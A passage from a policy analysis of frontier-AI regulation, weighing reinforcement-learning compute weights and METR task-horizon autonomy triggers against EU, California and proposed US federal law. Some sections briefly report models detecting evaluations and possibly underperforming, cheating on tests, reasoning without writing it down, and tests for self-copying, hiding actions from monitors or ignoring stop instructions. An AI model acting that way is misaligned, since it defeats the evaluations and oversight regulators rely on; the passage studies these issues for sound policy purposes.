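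A legislature could avoid that argument by giving all private data generation the higher weight, but this would penalise developers that do no reinforcement learning. According to the joint article by Epoch AI and AI Policy Perspectives, generating synthetic data for the phi-4 language model took about 25% of its pre-training compute budget. A weight of 10 would roughly triple the model's counted total. The total would also depend on how many answers the developer discarded, since generating 100 answers for each one kept takes ten times as much compute as generating ten.

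### Splitting the work

Reinforcement learning is easier to split up than pre-training. Chips that update a model together have to exchange results constantly, but attempts at separate tasks, called rollouts, don't depend on each other. A developer can generate rollouts on chips rented from several cloud companies and run only the updates on its own chips.

Rahman and Tajdari cite an argument that regulators can detect training split across cloud companies as long as each company can classify the work on its own chips. This method would catch the updates, but each company would probably classify the rollouts as inference. A rule that closes this gap would have to cover large inference customers too. Erben and colleagues discuss know-your-customer rules, similar to those for banks, under which cloud companies identify everyone with access to more than a set amount of compute. These rules don't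 depend on classifying the work, but they would also cover many ordinary businesses, and cloud companies may resist giving up their clients' confidentiality. Scher and Thiergart add that inspectors should assume customers who appear unrelated may be acting for one developer.

A developer could also buy its rollouts. The Commission's rule on private synthetic data doesn't depend on who generated the data, so the compute used to generate purchased data should count, but the buyer may not know how much that was. UltraFeedback, a dataset of model answers with ratings, used 17 models, many of them from companies that don't disclose their compute. A law could require sellers to disclose the compute with the data, but they would have to measure it and might reveal how many attempts they rejected. If the seller belongs to the same group of companies as the developer, regulators could treat the firms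 as one, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest for spending tests.

Splitting a run into instalments is simpler to deal with. Pistillo and Villalobos apply their 15% limit for fine-tuning to all instalments together, so ten small runs count as one large run. They exempt smaller amounts because no regulator could track every model. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than a million, including over 80,000 modified versions of Llama.

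That exemption would work badly with an RL weight. For the model in the example, a developer could use 1.35 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, or 15% of pre-training compute, without counting any of it. With a weight of 10, exceeding that amount would add 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP to the total at once. Developers would have a strong reason to stay just below the limit, as they would with the EU's one-third threshold for modifying other companies' models. Counting only the part above 15% would remove the jump but leave the first 15% uncounted.

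Developers can also split reinforcement learning among several models. Suppose a company makes ten copies of the example model and trains each on a different kind of work, using 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP per copy. If it merges them into one model, both the Commission and Erben and colleagues would count the shared pre-training once and add all ten reinforcement-learning runs, for a total of 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. If it keeps them separate and uses software to send each request to the right specialist, Erben and colleagues would count each one separately. Each model would stay at 9.35 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's limit, while customers used what looked like one capable agent.

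Erben and colleagues argue that such a group of models usually has no abilities that its members lack. That seems right for answering separate questions, but less so for a long task in which one specialist finds a security flaw and another writes the exploit. A regulator could add up the compute of all the models in a product, but then a company that offered many harmless specialists would reach the limit too, and its total would change whenever it added or removed one.

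### Distilling from an RL-trained teacher

Distillation can remove the reinforcement-learning term from a model's weighted compute total. A student model that imitates the solutions of an RL-trained teacher learns some of the teacher's skill at using tools and planning, but its own training includes no reinforcement learning.

Suppose the example model is the teacher and writes 10^11 tokens of solutions, which takes 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The student has 2 × 10^10 parameters and trains on 10^13 tokens in total, which takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's total under the Commission's rules is about 1.22 × 10^24 FLOP, because the rules count the compute used to generate private data but not the compute used to train the teacher. An RL weight of 10 or 40 doesn't change this total.

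Pistillo and Villalobos offer two counter-rules. One would cover the student whenever its teacher is above the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. With a plain count, this rule would not cover the student in the example, because the teacher's total is only 9.35 × 10^24. With a weight of 10, the teacher's total rises to 1.25 × 10^25, and the law would cover both models. Weighting would therefore help with distillation only if coverage passed from teacher to student. Regulators would also have to find out about teachers that exist only inside a company, and Pistillo and Villalobos concede that this depends on how thoroughly regulators check.

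Their other proposal, the tenfold lower threshold for distilled models, would cover this student without requiring any information about its teacher, but it would also apply equally to students of harmless and dangerous teachers. They argued that the burden would be manageable because fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2024, though they expected that the number using these low-compute techniques could grow a lot.

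A third option is to add the teacher's compute to the student's. The joint article by Epoch AI and AI Policy Perspectives identifies three amounts of compute relevant to distillation: the student's training, the teacher's training, and the generation of the teacher's outputs. Adding all three would prevent a developer from hiding reinforcement learning in a teacher, but a company that distilled five small models from one teacher would report the teacher's training compute five times. Dividing that compute among the students would require knowing how much each had learned, and Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to convert such gains into compute.

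Any rule that depends on the teacher model would be hardest on developers who train on another company's model. Six people developed Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from the outputs of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Such a small team can't look up how much reinforcement learning went into a commercial model, and it might take on a frontier developer's duties because of training it neither paid for nor knew about.

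## Can task horizons be measured well enough to carry legal duties?

An autonomy trigger avoids most of these accounting problems, but it depends on task-horizon scores, which have become less precise as models have improved. Attaching legal duties to these scores would also give developers a reason to want low ones.

### Scores at the edge of the task set

METR's horizon chart already has political influence. Nguyen and Fithian credit it with helping to start the campaign for a slowdown in AI development, whose supporters include Senator Bernie Sanders and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The version they studied ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026, so it doesn't include the stronger models that came later. When METR added an early version of Mythos, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

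The precision had been falling for months. The table gives three earlier scores and compares each with a possible legal limit of eight hours.

| Model | 50% horizon | Range | Top of range divided by bottom | Position relative to eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min | 4.7 | below |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 11 | unclear |
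| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h | 12 | unclear |

The Opus 4.6 figures come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally and writes that it is very hard to distinguish levels of ability in this range.

The interval for Opus 4.5 dates from December 2025. To keep up with newer models, METR raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January 2026, which made the intervals for recent models considerably narrower. Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, and in its February progress report, METR (2026) described even the larger set as "now nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could do almost all of it.

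To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, a tester needs many tasks that the model usually fails. METR reported in a March 2026 note on modelling assumptions that none of its tasks took longer than 30 hours. The upper bound of 66 hours for Opus 4.6 is therefore more than twice as long as any task the model attempted.

When there are too few hard tasks to test a model on, its estimated time horizon starts to depend on assumptions. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a different set of tasks and measures a narrower ability, which is how long a task the model can do without writing out its reasoning. The first estimate was 150 minutes. When the analysis added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that the model would fail all of them, the estimate dropped to about 19 minutes.

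METR has since changed its tasks again. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Longer tasks should help to separate the strongest models, but they also bring back an old problem, because METR has more often had to guess how long its longest tasks would take a person.

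### A range that crosses the limit

Suppose the legal limit is 8 hours and a test puts a model's task horizon between 4 and 24 hours. If the errors are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the central estimate is about 9.8 hours. If the range also has a 95% chance of containing the true horizon, the chance that the true horizon is above 8 hours is only about two in three, so a regulator who applied the law to every model with this result would be wrong about a third of the time.

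That range is also wide compared with the speed of progress. Newsroom America reports that horizons in METR's original chart double every four months. At that rate, the best models would take about ten months to go from 4 hours to 24.

Legislators could attach different duties to the two ends of the range. If the upper end passed eight hours, the developer would have to notify the regulator and pay for a more precise test. It would have to take expensive precautions only once the lower end also passed eight hours. Under this rule, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have triggered no duties, and both Claude models would have triggered only the duties to notify and test.

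The published intervals also leave out some uncertainty. METR calculates them by repeatedly resampling its task families, tasks and attempts, which shows how much the score depends on the particular tasks used but takes the shape of the curve and the human times as given. In a LessWrong reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) finds that including the uncertainty in human times widens the intervals by 14%.

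The next table applies several defensible changes to the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. The percentages come from METR's March note, except the last, which is ErnestScribbler's range for horizons in general.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out tasks that are public | 40% lower | 7.2 hours |
| Fit another reasonable curve | up to 35% lower | as low as 7.8 hours |
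| Correct for errors in human times | about 30% lower, possibly 0 to 60% | 8.4 hours, possibly 4.8 to 12 |
| Cap every task's length at eight hours | 10 to 15% lower | 10.2 to 10.8 hours |
| Take failed human attempts into account | 28 to 47% higher | 15 to 18 hours |

METR replies in its note that reasonable analytical choices generally keep the estimate inside the published interval, and that task selection matters more. That is a good defence of the chart as research, because estimates of 7 hours and 12 hours both fit the same upward trend. But if the legal limit were 8 hours, the same model would be under it by the first estimate and over it by the second.

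One of METR's checks would look especially strange in court, because a better record on easy tasks made a model look less able on hard ones. Opus 4.6 had failed a few very short tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model passed everything under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. Each model's fitted curve has a single steepness, so unexpected failures on short tasks make the whole curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Using the same steepness for all models reduces the problem, and METR found that it also predicts results on unseen tasks better, as did Nguyen and Fithian.

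Corrections can change a model's legal status too. In March METR fixed a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons, which lowered some of them by up to 20%. A model that had scored 9 hours could have dropped to 7.2 and left the law's scope without anyone changing the model. A statute would need to specify which versions of the tasks and analysis it relies on, and whether a correction applies to models already tested.

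### Errors in the human times

METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, which varies a great deal from person to person. The March note estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. Averaging several attempts helps, but Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks in the current set had no usable human completion time, so METR used an expert's estimate.

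These errors matter most if they are all in the same direction. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide horizons by 2.3. Opus 4.6's horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

METR times people who start without knowledge of the project, so it suggests reading a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or freelance contractor. A law could adopt that definition, but an eight-hour task would then be quite different from a day's work for one of a company's own engineers.

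Comparisons between models are more reliable than the measured hours. If METR overestimates the length of a task, it does so for every model that attempts it. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, and the bias this could cause remains untested. Legislators could therefore set the trigger relative to a named model, for instance at the measured horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 on the same tasks. That would resemble the equivalence clause that California dropped from SB 1047, but with a direct test of autonomy. The regulator would have to keep the old model available and run it again whenever the tasks changed.

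Task horizons also don't form an even scale. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI, so Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A limit of ten minutes would therefore separate models that differ very little.

On the task set that METR used until May, a workable limit therefore had to be between half an hour and 16 hours. Leading models are now at the top of that range or beyond it, so the test worked best for models behind the frontier. A horizon trigger may be most useful for those models, because a compute threshold or company test already covers the largest developers, but a forty-person company with a strong hacking agent can escape both. METR's tasks could measure such an agent fairly well if its horizon were two or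 three hours, but much less well if it were 20 hours.

### Tidy tasks and real work

METR rejects the view that its time-horizon chart shows AI may soon replace much of the world's knowledge work, although Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing it for that reason. METR says its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and goals that no computer can score. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when someone judges the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

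Even within software, a horizon averages over large differences between tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A regulator concerned with one skill would learn more from a list of the tasks in each group than from the horizon.

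*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projected task horizons with internal figures from OpenAI and Google on how well their own models handle employees' work. At an 80% success rate, and matched by model, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the strongest models on 1 September 2026, the projection was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes. An eight-hour limit would easily cover these models if regulators used the projection, but would be 40 times the models' horizon if they used OpenAI's estimate.

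The size of this gap is open to dispute. Naam converted the projected horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks; METR did not measure them. Naam also responds to critics who doubt that the index is the right basis and suggest that some of the work inside the companies may have been impossible.

However, other evidence supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI tried Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative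 tasks but said that much more work was needed.

This evidence weakens the case for a general autonomy trigger more than the case for one limited to hacking, because hacking resembles METR's tidy tasks fairly closely. An AI trying to run a research programme, or to survive on its own outside its developer's control, would face vague goals and slow feedback.

### When developers want a low score

A long task horizon is currently good publicity, since businesspeople as well as researchers share METR's chart, so developers have reason to help METR get the best out of a new model. A legal trigger would reverse that incentive for any developer near the limit. METR's experience with voluntary testing is therefore weak evidence of how the same companies would behave if a high score cost them money.

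A developer that tested its own model could understate the model's task horizon without falsifying anything. It could stop trying to raise the score while it was still below the legal threshold, or run the test with little compute. Tillman observed that some models keep improving when they think for longer, so a low-compute score may be far below what a customer who can pay for more compute could achieve.

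A model can also distort its own score by behaving differently when it detects a test, so even an honest developer may submit a misleading result. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs that the model could detect when it was being evaluated, though these don't prove that it deliberately underperformed.

Testers have some ways to check whether a model deliberately underperformed or cheated. For its review of GPT-5, METR used AI to read the reasoning the model wrote during the tests. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that this helped establish that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and caught many cases of cheating. This check will probably become less reliable. Wang and colleagues found that better pre-training lets models reason more without writing it down.

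### Safeguards for a legal test

The most obvious safeguard is an independent tester, but the tester's report has to be independent too. METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement and states that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the published text. According to Naam, Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from a November 2026 report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Because companies have real secrets to protect, a law could let the developer redact the public version of a report but require the evaluator to send the full version to the regulator. It could also have the regulator assign the evaluator, so that a developer couldn't choose a lenient one.

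Evaluators would need a version of the model without its safeguards, because a released model may refuse to write an exploit and a test would count the refusal as a failed task. Someone who stole the weights might remove that refusal cheaply. Testing both versions would show the regulator what the model can do and how much of it the safeguards block. The unrestricted version is dangerous to hand over, so the developer might have to host the test on its own secure computers while the evaluator controls the tasks.

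Minimum standards for elicitation would make half-hearted testing harder. A statute or standards body could specify the tools, the computing budget, the number of attempts and some practice on separate tasks, but any fixed list would go out of date quickly. It might be better to require evaluators to use tools at least as good, and computing budgets at least as large, as those the developer uses in its own work or offers its best customers. The developer would also have to disclose any internal tests that gave a longer horizon than the official one.

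That requirement needs penalties for false statements, because outsiders can't easily verify some facts about a test, such as whether the developer trained on the tasks or submitted its strongest version of the model. METR already relies on companies' answers. Its GPT-5 review included an assurance checklist, and OpenAI's replies made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. When Opus 4.6 did unexpectedly well on public tasks, METR asked Anthropic whether the company had trained on them, and Anthropic said it had not.

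Under a legal trigger, a named executive could sign such answers, with a penalty for knowingly false ones. Regulators should not fine a developer just because a later test finds a higher horizon, since that would punish honest mistakes in a measurement that is often wrong by a factor of two.

### Dangers without an agreed measure

None of these safeguards helps if nobody knows what to test. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objected in its June 2026 analysis of OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation that loss of control and self-improvement have no agreed measure. A longer task horizon makes both more plausible, but legislators would be setting a threshold based on software tasks and hoping that it corresponds to those risks.

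METR has since tried to estimate self-improvement more directly. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and said it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which the forecasters convert into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone.

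According to the LessWrong critique of OpenAI's framework, Anthropic's own policy sets its level at a twofold speed-up. METR's central estimate is exactly twofold, the estimate for AI's share is lower, and the range extends well above and below that level. A law triggered by a twofold speed-up would face the same uncertainty as one triggered by an eight-hour horizon, and the public couldn't check the evidence because so much of it is redacted.

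Experiments can measure part of this more cleanly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning program run faster. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

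This test includes a person using the model, which a horizon test does not, and random assignment makes it more likely that the model caused the difference. But it was a pilot on one task, and it compared two recent models. OpenAI's High level for self-improvement compares a model's help with what researchers had in 2024, so testing for that level would require a comparison group using 2024 tools. Optimising a program is also only one part of research, and METR's November results suggest that models are much weaker at deciding what is worth investigating.

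Loss of control has no natural unit of measurement. A tester can try to find out whether a model could copy itself to another computer, hide an action from a monitor or keep working after an instruction to stop. Nobody knows how to combine those results into a probability that the model would escape control, or what probability should count as too high. This objection is much weaker for cyberattacks, where OpenAI has already defined a Critical level and applied it to Astra.

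### Several tests or a written argument

Instead of a single task horizon, a law could use separate autonomy tests for software work, breaking into networks, speeding up research and evading oversight. Separate tests would detect a model that is excellent at hacking but mediocre at everything else. Developers would also find it harder to keep every score low without making the model less useful.

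More tests bring more false alarms, though. If a harmless model has a 5% chance of wrongly exceeding each of five independent limits, the chance that it exceeds at least one is

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%

If five tests were independent, requiring two positive results instead of one would cut the chance of a false alarm from 23% to about 2%, but the law would then miss a model that specialises in hacking. It would be better to repeat a test before any expensive duty begins, ideally with new tasks so that the same flaw doesn't produce the same false alarm. The 23% figure is probably too high, since models tend to do well or badly on many tests together.

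The other alternative is a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a model is unlikely to cause a particular kind of harm. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has roughly this form. METR had previously found that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from a model replicating on its own. The new model's horizon fitted the existing trend, and METR saw no risky change in its architecture, training incentives or the ways it could act, so METR concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement.

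An imprecise horizon matters less in such an argument. METR's range for the model went up to 5 hours 50 minutes, and the conclusion could hold even if the true horizon was at the top of that range. The argument could also include facts that scores leave out, such as how OpenAI trained the model. It becomes harder to make as models improve, because a developer can no longer rely on the model being too weak and has to show that its safeguards work.

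A safety case is useful only if someone competent to judge it can reject it. METR doubted Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research but had no power to stop anything. A regulator would need staff who understand the evidence and authority to order more tests or delay a release. It would also need a simpler rule for deciding who has to write a safety case, which could be based on compute or company size without measuring autonomy.

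## Can developers predict the rule, and can regulators update it?

A developer needs to know its duties while it can still carry them out. If a rule uses an unweighted compute total, the developer can usually work out its duties before training starts. If the rule weights RL compute or sets a separate post-training limit, those duties can change during training. If it uses an autonomy trigger, nobody knows them until the model exists.

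### When a developer finds out

The EU's two-week notification deadline can start before training ends, because under the European Commission's guidelines a provider should give notice once it can reasonably foresee that its model is likely to pass 10^25 FLOP. If compute is counted without weighting, providers can mostly foresee this from their training plans. A provider that plans to use 6 × 10^24 FLOP can exceed its plan by 50% and still be below the threshold.

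A weight makes the plan less reliable. The model in the opening example used 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, which leaves 10^24 under the EU's limit. With a weight of 10, that is room for only 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning. Suppose the developer plans 8 × 10^22, for a weighted total of 9.8 × 10^24. Scores are still rising at the end, so it extends the run by half. The weighted total becomes 1.02 × 10^25, and the law now applies. Without the weight, the total would rise only from 9.08 × 10^24 to 9.12 × 10^24.

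The developer can still avoid crossing the threshold, because it can watch the count rise and stop training. The same is true of a separate post-training limit. The two-week notification period would presumably start when the developer decided to extend the run, and a company that routinely extends its runs might have to notify at the outset. Duties that apply at earlier stages are a bigger problem. The EU expects adequate security from the start of the large pre-training run. A developer that crosses the threshold in the last week of reinforcement learning can tighten its security then, but it can't undo a theft that happened months earlier.

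An autonomy trigger gives developers less control because they have to build and test a model to find out whether the law applies. By then, their staff may already be using it. The EU guidelines treat internal use as placing a model on the market if the model is used in processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. This would probably cover an agent that helps run a customer service, but it might not cover one that only speeds up research on the next model, which is one of the uses an autonomy trigger is meant to catch.

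A two-week deadline that ran from the test result would also give developers a reason to delay the test, so the law would have to set the test dates. Forecasts could give some earlier warning. The Commission already accepts forecast benchmark results from providers who argue that a model above the compute threshold lacks high-impact capabilities. But a forecast horizon would be at least as uncertain as a measured one, and the uncertainty range for a measured horizon can span a factor of ten.

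### Clear definitions and fair notice

According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, when a law's scope is unclear, some companies comply unnecessarily and others break the law without realising it. The public gets weaker protection and pays for more litigation. A compute threshold largely avoids these problems. A definition based on capabilities suits duties that apply before release better than duties that apply during development.

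President Biden's Executive Order 14110 contained both a broad definition and a placeholder. The broad definition covered models that perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk, including evading human control through deception. The placeholder set a threshold in number of operations, so it was the only definition from which a company could tell what to check.

A legislature could also define the covered models by how well regulators understand them, which *Legal Considerations* calls an epistemic element. US chemical law works this way. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies make or have made in the United States, and a manufacturer needs a licence for anything that isn't on it. An AI regulator could similarly list familiar combinations of base model and training method, so that an old base model with a new kind of reinforcement learning would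 count as new. Developers would know from the start that a new model was covered, and would be unsure only about when it would stop being covered. But someone would have to decide how different a model must be to count as new, since no two training runs are quite alike, while a chemical is the same substance whoever makes it.

Even a compute definition can be unclear about timing. The July 2026 U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act covers a company that has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more compute than the limit. A company halfway through its first such run hasn't trained one yet, so it could argue that the bill doesn't apply. California's law avoids this by covering a company that intends to use that much compute.

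Some developers can't know that a rule applies to them, even if the rule is clear, and the EU deals with this in two ways. If a company modifies another company's model and can't find out or estimate the original compute, the Commission substitutes a default figure. If the Commission designates a model that is below the compute threshold, the provider's duties begin only when the Commission informs it. But a provider whose model crosses the threshold has the duties from that moment, even while it contests them, and the Commission can fine it for failing to notify.

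Designation would be the fairer way to apply an autonomy trigger, since a developer wouldn't break the law merely by building a model that turned out to be more capable than expected. But a designated provider must wait at least six months before asking the Commission to reconsider, which could be a long time for a small company.

The July bill gives a company that first qualifies as a large frontier developer a grace period of at least 90 days to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. That would be enough time to repeat an autonomy test like METR's, which takes one to two weeks. But if the best models' horizons double every four months, roughly their recent pace, they would grow by nearly 70% in 90 days.

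### Updating a definition under US law

Legislatures can leave the details of a definition to an agency, which can usually change them faster than Congress can amend a statute. But a federal agency normally has to publish its proposal, invite comments, respond to them and publish the final rule, then wait another 30 to 60 days. *Legal Considerations* puts the time from proposal to final rule at several months to several years. For economically significant rules, review by a White House office typically adds several months. Agencies can skip some steps for good cause, as the Bureau of Industry and Security did for chip exports to China in October 2023, and Congress can shorten the process by statute.

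These delays would cause more problems for an RL weight than for a plain limit. At the 2025 growth rate of reasoning compute, the right weight would have fallen about fourfold in three to five months. An agency that took a year to adopt a weight would have adopted an outdated one. Writing the weight in bands, or with a schedule of reductions, would help because the agency wouldn't need a new rule each time the weight changed.

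Sometimes a threshold's unit of measurement stops being useful. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon reached the limit, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. An agency allowed to change only the number of operations in an AI law could keep up with larger training runs, but it couldn't respond if total operations were no longer a good way to identify dangerous models.

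Recent Supreme Court decisions make it riskier for an agency to stretch its powers. *Loper Bright* ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a dispute over the phrase "small electric motor". The Department of Energy said it covered motors of up to 3 horsepower, and manufacturers argued that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. In 2011 a court upheld the department's reading because it was reasonable. Today a court would decide for itself which reading was better.

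An agency that tried to add an RL weight by reinterpreting its statute would have a weaker case than the Department of Energy had. People can disagree about what "small" means, but a statute that refers to a quantity of operations leaves little room for counting one operation as ten.

The major questions doctrine is a further obstacle, because under it courts require clear authorisation from Congress before an agency can decide a matter of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical licensing law that lets an agency define and update "the set of technical conditions" for covered models. The agency uses a compute threshold for ten years, until a new kind of AI reaches leading capabilities with little compute and the agency tries to add a capability test. Even with that broad wording, a court inclined against regulation might find the authorisation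 too vague to allow the new test.

That is close to what would happen if an agency moved from a compute threshold to an autonomy trigger. Congress could reduce the risk by stating in the statute that the agency may weight stages of training differently, set separate limits for them, or add a measure of autonomy, and by specifying the risks that should guide the choice. This guidance would also help if the Court became stricter about how much rule-making Congress may delegate, as some commentators expect.

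### What each regulator may change

The July FRONTIER Act gives the regulator very little room to update its thresholds. An under secretary of commerce may raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, and must review them at least every two years. Any increase takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication and applies only to duties that arise after that.

The under secretary's power to change the thresholds doesn't match the bill's instructions for using it. The bill requires the under secretary to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others, and to take better algorithms into account. But better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, because developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations. The under secretary could not lower the threshold to cover efficient models trained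 with reinforcement learning, even after publishing a finding that they had become the main danger.

The restriction does protect developers. Because the threshold can only rise, a company below it can be sure of staying outside the law until Congress acts or its own training grows. That is a strong version of the "clear rules of the road" that Representative Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, promised developers, according to Ripon Advance.

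The under secretary would have more freedom over what covered companies must do. The bill requires regulations setting minimum standards for safety frameworks, with a review every year. Those frameworks must explain how a developer identifies dangerous capabilities and assesses each model for them. The under secretary could probably use this power to require horizon tests from large developers, but the results wouldn't bring any new company under the law.

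The EU AI Act is much more flexible. The Commission can adjust the compute threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and can add benchmarks and indicators to keep up with technology. A task horizon could be one of these additions, because the Act already provides for using benchmarks to identify high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also consider capability evaluations when it designates a single model.

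An RL weight fits the Act less well because Article 51(2) refers to an amount of computation, and a weighted sum isn't one. The Commission might be able to add the weighted figure as a separate indicator, but it would have a stronger legal basis for lowering the whole threshold or individually designating models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. Rewriting the guidelines would not be enough, since they don't bind the courts.

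California's Department of Technology can recommend a weight for reinforcement-learning compute or an autonomy trigger in its review of SB 53's definitions, but adopting either would require new legislation. Other states would not automatically follow. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think tank's comparison of state laws, lists California, New York and Illinois as having enacted frontier AI legislation, so a developer could soon have to count compute differently in different states.

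The next table includes two older measures with broader or different powers.

| Law or bill | Power to change coverage | RL weight without new legislation? | Autonomy trigger without new legislation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Adjust the threshold, add benchmarks, designate single models | Doubtful | Probably |
| California SB 53 | Recommend changes | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Raise the thresholds | No | No, but possibly tests for developers already covered |
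| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | Change the operation counts for training and fine-tuning | No, but the agency could have lowered the fine-tuning limit | No |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Define and update the technical conditions | Probably | Probably, with a risk of legal challenge |

It is unclear whether the revised FRONTIER Act keeps the July bill's one-way power. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three federal proposals under discussion in December 2026 would override stronger state laws. If Congress passed one of them with an unweighted compute count, California could still add an RL weight. Developers would then have to keep two compute totals for the same model, the kind of patchwork that the July bill's sponsors wanted to avoid.

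### How many models will pass the thresholds

A power to raise thresholds makes more sense if the main worry is that too many models will pass them. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would exceed the EU and US limits by the end of each year. They projected that the total compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year and assumed that 30 to 40% of it would go into training released models. They divided that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets.

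| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

These are running totals, and each year adds more models than the last. The EU Act's duties would not apply to all of them, because some developers might never offer their models in Europe and some image or video models might not count as general-purpose. But the forecast leaves out companies that modify existing models, and its database includes only notable models, so the medians are more likely to be too low than too high.

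Kumar and Manning checked the method by applying it to the years 2020 through 2023, and their ranges contained every actual count. That was an easy test, because they had used data from those same years to build the forecast.

Later counts are lower than the forecast. In May 2026, Epoch AI's list had three models above 10^26 FLOP, which is the bottom of the range forecast for the end of 2025 and far below the 12 to 38 expected by the end of 2026. The list had about 18 models above 10^25 FLOP, but Kumar and Manning cite an Epoch AI count of about 30 from April 2025. A running total can't fall, so the two counts must have used different rules or standards of evidence. Missing disclosures explain some of the shortfall above 10^26 FLOP. But Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP suggests that some of the shortfall is real, and that developers have been improving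 models without making every run larger.

If so, Congress may be preparing for the wrong problem. A power to raise the limit but not lower it would help a regulator overwhelmed by large, harmless models, but it would do nothing about a small number of efficient, dangerous ones. An RL weight would put more models over the limit, so a legislature that adopted one might also want to let the regulator raise the limit.

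### A limit tied to the largest run

Kumar and Manning also examine a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. If C(max) is the compute of the largest existing model, the law would cover a new model when

C > C(max) / 10

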